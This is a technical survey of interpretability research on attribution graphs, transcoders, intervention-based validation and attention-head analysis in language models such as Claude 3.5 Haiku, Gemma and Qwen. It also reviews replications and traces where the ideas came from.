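Anthropic has not released its training code, so other researchers built open versions. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and lets users change features and rerun the model. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, and keeps the transcoders' decoders, which are often much larger than the model, on disk until they are needed. Users can trace Gemma 2 2B on a free cloud GPU, or through the website Neuronpedia without writing code. The library's graph of Gemma 2 2B answering the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas included features for Texas, as Haiku's graph did.

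The resources needed for training limit the method. Hanna and colleagues released per-layer transcoders with the library for models of up to 14 billion parameters, but CLTs only for models with 1 and 2 billion.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training CLTs. They trained one with about a million features on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. The activations for 300 million training tokens took up about 20 terabytes. Storing them in 8-bit precision and compressing them reduced this to about 4 terabytes, but introduced a 12.5 percent error in the stored values. Draye and colleagues also tried to train directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable, so they kept minimising reconstruction error as a substitute.

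The Cross-Layer TopK method of Zhuo and colleagues, published in November 2026, changes how training limits the number of active features. A penalty controls this number only indirectly, so developers may need several training runs to reach the number they want. Allowing the same number in every layer gives exact control but ignores the fact that middle layers are harder to reconstruct. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together for each token, by activation multiplied by decoder length, and keeps a fixed number of them. Zhuo and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers:

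| Method | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Features that never fire | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Here a feature counts as never firing if it did not activate during roughly the last 8 million training tokens. The new method had the best result on both graph scores, averaged over 100 prompts, but its margins were small. The JumpReLU baseline used a different penalty from the one Ameisen and colleagues used, so the table does not compare the new method with their exact method. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, probably because it had more active features. Better reconstruction therefore does not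 guarantee a more complete graph.

The number of active features is fixed, so the software can skip the inactive ones when it computes the reconstruction, which made each training step 2.9 times faster. Reconstruction still improves slowly as CLTs get larger. In the range Zhuo and colleagues tested, doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11 percent. At that rate, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features.

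Two papers extend attribution graphs beyond text, both using per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B answers questions about images, and finds that features representing a concept in both visual and semantic form appear only in the higher layers. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts the method to the image generator FLUX.1, where tracing one feature at one generation step takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100.

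## Testing an attribution graph by intervening on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which by construction matches the original model's output on one prompt but may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with no error on its training text could have learned a different function from the real MLPs, and so be inaccurate on unfamiliar text. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely". To test this example, they would change feature A in the original model and measure the effect on B and X.

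### Constrained and iterative patching

Activation patching overwrites a head or neuron in one place, but a CLT feature writes to the MLP outputs of many layers in the original model. Suppressing the feature by subtracting its decoder vector at each of those layers as the model runs can count the effect twice.

Suppose a feature F in layer 1 adds 1 unit to the output of the layer-2 MLP and 1 unit to the output of the layer-3 MLP. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP may write its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. If so, subtracting F's unit at layer 2 while the model runs also lowers the layer-3 MLP's output by 1 unit. Subtracting F's unit at layer 3 as well brings the total drop to 3 units, although F contributed only 2. The excess can grow large over many layers.

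Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature, a multiplier M and a range of layers.
3. For each layer ℓ in the range, compute a new MLP output: new output(ℓ) = stored output(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ). Here a is the feature's activation and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer.
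4. Run the model with the MLPs in the range fixed at these new outputs and the attention patterns fixed at their stored values. The MLPs after the range compute as usual.
5. Read off the activations of later features and the logits.

Setting M = 0 removes the feature, and setting M = −1 reverses the sign of its contribution. In the example, M = 0 lowers the outputs of layers 2 and 3 by 1 unit each, which gives the correct total drop of 2.

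The researcher has to decide where the range ends. A short range leaves out some of what the feature writes, while a long one leaves few layers that can respond. A range that covers the whole model tests nothing, because the researcher has then set every MLP output. In the "DAG" acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and above. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off when the range ended just before layer 13, and to shrink when it extended further.

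Ameisen and colleagues also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range as the change spreads through them, then inserts the resulting state into the model at the end of the range. This includes knock-on effects within the range, but only as the CLT computes them. Errors also build up because the method encodes and decodes the activations again at every layer. They prefer constrained patching for testing a graph's edges because it changes less at once.

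### Which predictions can fail

Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C raises the logit of token X. With the attention patterns fixed, the edge from A to B is the amount that A adds to B's input, so removing A will almost certainly confirm the edge. The result is guaranteed if the range of layers in the intervention ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream.

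C and X provide the real test, because they change as predicted only if the original model's MLPs, which the researcher leaves free to respond after the range, react to the change in B as the CLT features do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the prediction can fail. Mechanisms missing from the graph can overwhelm the predicted effect, or the path from B to C may not exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because these changes are simple to interpret and do not depend on how the CLT divides up the computation.

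A graph can also be wrong about which paths are separate. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' graph has one path from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" that promotes basketball. Suppressing the features on either path sharply lowered the logit of "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the features of the other path, as expected of parallel paths.

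### Changing the last digit of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the sum's last digit and its size. Ameisen and colleagues tested these paths by setting groups of features to the negative of their original values.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" on the first number reduced activity all along the last-digit path, including the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and the features for sums ending in 5. The size path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently output 98 instead of 95, with the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the low-precision features for "about 30" and "about 59" had the opposite effect on the two paths.

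Suppressing "ends in 9" also changed only the last digit, but the model output 91. If it had added 6 to itself, the answer would have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The two results support the claim that the paths are separate, but they do not show that the model follows a rule simple enough for us to predict its answer after an intervention.

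Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the same test on another sum would be, because they had labelled the feature without looking for it in citations.

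When asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation does not match the graph.

### How well graphs predict interventions in general

Case studies show that some of a graph's predictions hold. Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer research model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output, as computed from the graph, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output, and both were better predictors than its activation alone.

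For pairs of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with how much the second changed in the model when they ablated the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. Few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. However, each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, so direct effects on features that read the residual stream within those layers were nearly guaranteed. The correlation therefore probably overstates how well a graph predicts indirect effects.

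A more demanding test evaluates the local replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to that model and the original, with attention patterns fixed in both. They compared the resulting changes in activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. A breakdown by layer for the largest CLT gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8.

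The match got much worse over later layers. The direction of the movement drifted gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the sizes diverge because the local replacement model keeps the divisors in layer normalisation fixed, while the original model recomputes them.

Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but their responses to changes did not match the original model's more closely. The direction of their responses was slightly less accurate, and the size was considerably less accurate. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it built up slightly faster after several layers.

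These measurements are hard to reconcile with the successful case studies, perhaps partly because the case studies use a weaker test. Researchers usually change a whole group of features and check only whether other groups and the output change in the predicted direction. They also tend to try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is coarse. A faithful graph should predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature.

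### Pushing features below zero

Setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues usually push it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often need activations well above its normal range. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" group (M = −1) had little effect on the answer, but a multiplier of −5 did affect it. That group contains a single feature and acts on the output indirectly, through the "say DA_" group.

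Lindsey and colleagues needed similar strengths in Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, suppressed the antonym features, and added synonym features found on an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language, but only once the added features reached about 4 times their normal activation. The researchers set them to 6 times normal.

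Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features they identify are only part of each mechanism, so they have to intervene more strongly to make up for the rest. If so, the direction of an effect is informative but its size is not. Strong interventions can also put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, as zeroing an activation can. A JumpReLU feature is never negative in normal operation, so setting one to a negative value gives the CLT's decoder an input it never had in training.

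### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, so the results could not influence the grouping.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. Suppressing the "Texas" features and adding "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". Swapping in features for places that are not US states sometimes required stronger activations. The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin",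 so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a memorised shortcut.

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. This finding was less expected, because a model that outputs one token at a time might not choose a rhyme until the end of the line.

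The interventions support the idea that these features help to determine the line:

- Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break, and had no effect at other tokens.
- The "rabbit" features also contributed to the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed them, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead.
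- In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. After "There once was a bot named Claude", for instance, the second line became "who tried to be helpful and green".

That last line no longer rhymes, so the added feature overrode the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT lacks features for some words or the model does not always plan.

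The method's developers estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. When a graph works, an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up experiments. The developers describe the published cases as existence proofs and concede that the sample is biased towards what their tools can detect. A quarter is therefore a rough success rate for the method when its developers use it, and is weak evidence of how often a published graph is right.

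### Replications by other groups

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire later rebuilt the method and tested it on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had already identified the neurons involved. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 589,824 features and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

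The graph led to relevant features without much guidance. Several were active just before the larger of two numbers in ordinary text, and one even responded to a date in Roman numerals. But the features did not work quite like the known neurons, which raise the logits of years after the first date and lower those of earlier years. The feature with the strongest input to the answer "18" mostly raised the logits of years above 60, whatever the first date was, so it promoted 62 even after 90. Another was active only when the first date fell between 6 and 14. Goodfire made this comparison using logit attribution, which measures what a feature adds directly to each logit. This does not show whether GPT-2 small depends on these features in the way the graph represents.

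Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, describe reproducing many of the original findings on small models, though some parts were uninterpretable or missing. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has features that mark the end of a clause. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", and changing these features changes the continuation.

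The report is more critical of the addition graphs. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by operations resembling trigonometry, but transcoder graphs of the same task show lookup tables. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain that training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate features. Ameisen and colleagues had seen less of a conflict, describing their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the same method. The interventions on 36 + 59 cannot settle this, because intervening on a fragment of a helix would also change the answer.

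The report also shows that a replacement model can match the original model's output more closely without explaining it better. Further training on GPT-2 brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not raise the share of influence that the graphs trace through features.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested graphs on a much larger scale. They grouped the features of Gemma 2 2B automatically, according to how each one responded to a handful of related prompts, and ran 44,596 interventions of the Texas-to-California kind. For every pair of US states, they suppressed the features of one and amplified those of the other:

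| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The percentages show how often the model's answer changed to the intended one. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled sets. In 49 swaps to Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-labelled groups 38 times. Birardi and Paulo also let the attention patterns change, so their results do not depend on holding those patterns fixed.

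The scores are nevertheless generous. Birardi and Paulo added decoder vectors to the residual stream at later layers, which risks the double counting that constrained patching avoids. They also counted a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of feature groups worked, after searching for the best strength. Combinations that amplify only the features for the target answer can succeed even if the graph is wrong about the intermediate step. The random features went through the same procedure, so the gap between the columns is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, but weaker evidence that the graph's edges are right.

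### Planning in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked what an intervention has to show before researchers can speak of planning. A probe that predicts a later word is not enough, because a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning anything. They set two conditions for an internal representation of a future word or concept:

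- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later on.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to output earlier words that prepare for it.

One study used per-layer transcoders to test five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to output "accountant", it must first choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

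In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by 5 on prompts that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while multiplying random features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, which leaves only the direct effect on the output. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "a" or "an", and this kind of indirect effect cannot be confirmed from a direct edge.

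The evidence from rhyming couplets was mostly negative. At the end of each of 985 first lines, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added the features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for ordinary rhyming, so they met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the new lines and the original ones, then had the models finish them while still adding the features for the new rhyme. The models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme in either case, so although the intervention had changed the words before the rhyme, the new words did not prepare for it any better than the original ones.

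The 14-billion-parameter model showed some signs of planning a few words ahead. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the phrase "in the night". Such features occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

Lindsey and colleagues' result for Haiku may still be right, since the two studies differ in model, type of transcoder and test. But the choice of criterion matters a lot, because changing the last word of a line is much easier than showing that the rest of the line was written to fit it.

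Hanna and Ameisen describe their work as the largest study of feature circuits in open models. They note that open-source circuit research on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and that large-scale research on feature circuits is even rarer because few large models have open transcoders. Once the transcoders exist, their experiments take only about one day on a single Nvidia H200 GPU, though they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

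### Errors and suppressed features

Interventions can test only what the graph contains, so they cannot show what produced an error node. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases they could not trace the important circuits because the graph had too many error nodes. The malware request with scrambled spelling is an extreme example.

Suppressed features are easier to deal with because researchers can test them once they know which ones to look for. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport an invented person, Michael Batkin, plays, and Haiku normally replied that it could not find a record of him. When they activated the "known answer" features, Haiku named a sport, in one case chess. In the reverse experiment, activating the "unknown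 name" features did not make Haiku refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, so the circuit they describe is incomplete.

The same features helped explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Strongly suppressing them eventually led the model to decline to answer.

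Without paired prompts to compare, researchers don't yet have a general way to find the inactive features that matter among tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Connections that hold across all prompts don't solve the problem either, because researchers filter out accidental connections by keeping only pairs of features that are active together. This discards pairs in which one feature always prevents the other from activating.

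These gaps matter most when a graph shows nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues caution that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their method would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss one that existed.

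## What frozen attention leaves out, and attempts to put it back

An attribution graph keeps the attention patterns fixed from the original run, so it shows what a head copied from one token to another (the OV part) but not why the head attended to that token (the QK part). Ameisen and colleagues built their case studies around prompts for which this omission matters little. They also found many prompts for which it makes the graph "essentially useless", and describe two of them.

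### Two graphs that skip the deciding step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features for the token "Sally" connect to "say Sally" features and to the logit of "Sally". The graph thus traces the output to the earlier appearance of the name. But "sad" and "Whenever" also appeared earlier, and the graph does not show why the model copied "Sally" instead of either of them.

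Researchers already knew how this works in much smaller models. An induction head copies "Sally" because an earlier head has recorded, at the position of "Sally", that the previous token was "Aunt". Since earlier methods could uncover this mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph might be seen as "a kind of regression".

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", to the token "B" and to a "say B" feature. It does not show how the model picked 1945.

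Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three "correct answer" features active on the right option. Interventions showed that these features were crucial. They guessed that a head at the end of the prompt attends to whichever option has such features. But they could not rule out other explanations, such as a shared vector that ties "B" to "1945" and lets the model attend directly to the letter. Earlier research can fill the gap for the Aunt Sally prompt, but none explains the multiple-choice answer.

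### How patching finds the step in a small model

Suppose a model has two layers of 12 heads and no MLPs, and an induction head in its second layer completes the Aunt Sally prompt. A researcher runs a second prompt that begins "I always loved visiting Uncle Sally" and is otherwise identical. They then patch the induction head's three inputs from the second run into the original run, one at a time. If the head works as described, the results should be:

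| Patched input | Its content in the second run | Effect on the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the second "Aunt" | Current token is "Aunt", as before | Little or none |
| Key at "Sally" | Previous token was "Uncle", not "Aunt" | The head attends less to "Sally", and its logit falls |
| Value at "Sally" | Current token is "Sally", as before | Little or none |

Only the key matters, so the match depends on what came before "Sally". The researcher can then path-patch from each first-layer head to that key to find which head wrote the record. Testing the three inputs of all 24 heads takes 72 runs, and testing the 12 possible senders takes 12 more. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads in a similar way.

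The method takes little compute even in larger models, with 432 runs covering the inputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. But the researcher has to know which word to change. Using "Molly" instead of "Sally" in the second prompt would change the value without revealing anything about the match. The method also identifies heads, while the question about the Second World War needs an explanation in terms of concepts such as "correct answer".

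### Dividing an attention score among pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing information to the graph. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a query position t and a key position s is a product of the two residual streams:

score(t, s) = x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and the formula omits the constant scaling factor. Replacing each stream with its sparse autoencoder's sum and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

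contribution of a pair = (activation of query feature i) × (activation of key feature j) × uᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ

Here u is a feature's direction. The contributions, plus the terms for the constants and errors, add up exactly to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. In 2024, Ge and colleagues had already traced an important attention score back to individual features, but only for a single example.

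Suppose the second "Aunt" has two active features, "current token is Aunt" with activation 2 and "a name comes next" with activation 1. "Sally" also has two, "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 3 and "first name" with activation 1.

| Query feature | Key feature | Arithmetic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Aunt" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 3 × 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Current token is "Aunt" | First name | 2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
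| A name comes next | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 3 × 0 | 0 |
| A name comes next | First name | 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |

The score is 4.0, and three quarters of it comes from one pair.

For one head and one pair of positions, two active features on each side give four pairs, but 100 on each side give 10,000. The 14-token prompt has 105 pairs of positions, so at 100 features per side, the 144 heads of a model like GPT-2 small would produce about 150 million terms. Ameisen and colleagues had named this quadratic growth as the drawback of the approach.

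The number of pairs that matter may be much smaller. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies these pairs with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that cover several layers at once. It separates the part of a score that comes from the average query or key from the part that comes from specific features. In one example text, the interactions between specific features were sparse, and one pair was much stronger than any other. This is only one example, but Kamath and colleagues rely on similar sparsity when they sort the terms by size and read the largest.

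In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe an attempt at Anthropic to avoid the growth altogether. They trained separate sets of query and key features, and let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number. With one-dimensional features, they could reproduce the real attention patterns accurately only by making too many features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features they trained.

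QK attribution explains the score rather than the attention pattern. If "Sally" has a score of 4 and the other 13 positions score 0, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.81. If one other token also scored 4, the weight would fall to 0.45, even though every term in the table would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for the competing positions too, but they have to find the important ones by hand. Many models also add position information inside the attention layer, so a decomposition of the residual stream does not capture it.

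### Which head carried the edge

A researcher can use these scores only after working out which heads produced an edge in the graph. In a transcoder graph, an edge can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate each head's share of the edge, called its head loading. They had also tried placing features on the attention outputs while keeping transcoders for the MLPs, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

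With autoencoders on the residual stream, the strength of a connection through an MLP may again apply only to the prompt being studied, a problem that transcoders had solved.

### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally". These heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. In an earlier step, other heads carried "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, because features for a first name on the query side interacted with features for a preceding title on the key side. This is the previous-token step missing from the first graph, but here it depends on titles and names rather than position alone. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for later work.

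To test the explanation, they scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention, leaving what the heads would copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because later heads compensate, as the backup heads do on IOI. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

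With the name changed to "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ending in "Aunt Mary", the heads combined two separate matches. "Mary" on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" on the key side, and features for names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. The cross terms contributed little.

For the multiple-choice question, QK attribution supported the earlier guess. The heads that carried the answer tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, and report that the resulting changes in the answer support the mechanism. But they could not explain how the model computes the "correct answer" features. The features seem to combine "1945" with "end of World War 2", and error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

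Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. Features on "banana" contributed to both the "Yes" and the "No" answer, so a graph that adds up the contributions of all heads could not show what distinguished the two cases.

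They then suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

These tests change only the inputs to attention, so they are more specific than suppressing a feature throughout the model. But they cover only a handful of prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues do not expect the roles seen on those prompts to be the heads' only ones. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for inspecting attention heads, modelled on the displays researchers use to see how a feature behaves across a wide range of text.

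### Replacing the heads themselves

Analysing heads one by one is misleading when several heads perform one function together. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that take part in many concepts. Jermyn and colleagues tested for it in an 18-layer model, using features that move information between tokens through a learned mixture of the existing heads' patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. These features reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they cannot explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to replace a whole attention layer with many simpler heads. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the researchers could not overcome the training difficulties.

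He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got further with this idea. Their replacement layer, Lorsa, learns to predict the output of an attention layer from the same input. Each of its heads writes along a single direction, and only the most active heads count at each token:

| | Heads per layer in the model | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token | Separate QK parts in Lorsa |
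|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

He et al. used path patching to find Lorsa heads for known behaviours, including induction and name moving. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", a function to which two of Pythia's original heads contribute about equally. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads each correspond to several original heads.

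When Llama processes the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

In another test, He and colleagues had a language model score how well short descriptions of Lorsa heads fit the heads' behaviour. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia, Lorsa heads scored higher than autoencoder features in 6, lower in 3, and about the same in 15.

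Lorsa explains what information moves between tokens better than why it moves. Groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one QK part, because the replacement became less accurate when He and colleagues made the QK parts smaller. In early attempts, they also failed to find Lorsa heads that work together through queries or keys, as the previous token head and the induction head do in the Aunt Sally example. Most Lorsa heads were never active, which wasted much of the computation.

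OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in April 2026 that Neuronpedia users can build attribution graphs from these models for Qwen3-1.7B (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Each Lorsa node lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention, and the individual features that contributed most across all their partners. The announcement includes a graph for the Dallas and Austin question but no measurements of how faithful the graphs are.

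Other methods keep the original heads and look for the signals that steer attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that one part of the model writes and a later head uses to determine where to attend. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) keeps the sparse features but expresses their interactions as rules, in which one feature followed later by another makes an output feature more or less likely.

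Another option is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further until most of its attention weights are zero, then builds attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Across ten graphs for tasks including IOI and Greater-Than, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of the attribution. These graphs describe the retrained model, so a researcher who wants to explain the original would have to test them on the original.

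## Which ideas were inherited and which were reinvented

The attribution graph method's practice of freezing attention comes from a 2021 analysis of much smaller models, and other parts of the method are older. Here, an idea counts as inherited if there is a documented link between the later work and the earlier one, such as a citation, a shared author or an author's own account. It counts as reinvented if an equivalent already existed and the later researchers did not build on it.

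Reinvention is harder to establish than inheritance, because a paper may draw on earlier work without citing it. A shared author is weaker evidence of inheritance than an acknowledgement, because it shows that someone knew the earlier work but not that they used it.

| Idea | Earlier form | Later form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the indirect effect of a mediator | Causal statistics, 1992 and 2001 | Activation patching and causal tracing | Inherited |
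| Explaining an output with gradients | Integrated gradients, 2017 | Attribution patching | Inherited |
| Scoring a unit by gradient times activation | Network pruning, 2016 | Attribution patching | Probably reinvented |
| Passing relevance back through a network by fixed rules | Layer-wise relevance propagation | RelP | Inherited |
| Holding attention patterns fixed | Study of attention-only transformers, 2021 | Attribution graphs | Inherited |
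| Circuits as features joined by weights | Vision models, 2020 | Transcoder circuits and attribution graphs | Inherited after a gap |
| Comparing two prompts | Mediation analysis and patching | Search for suppressed features | Inherited, with a new purpose |

### From causal statistics to patching

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces activation patching back to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. Robins and Greenland in 1992, and Judea Pearl in 2001, defined direct and indirect effects that researchers could measure. In 2019, David Bau and colleagues intervened on a network's units by forcing neurons in an image generator on or off. Vig and colleagues later applied Pearl's measures to neurons and attention heads, adding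 a way to score each unit's causal importance.

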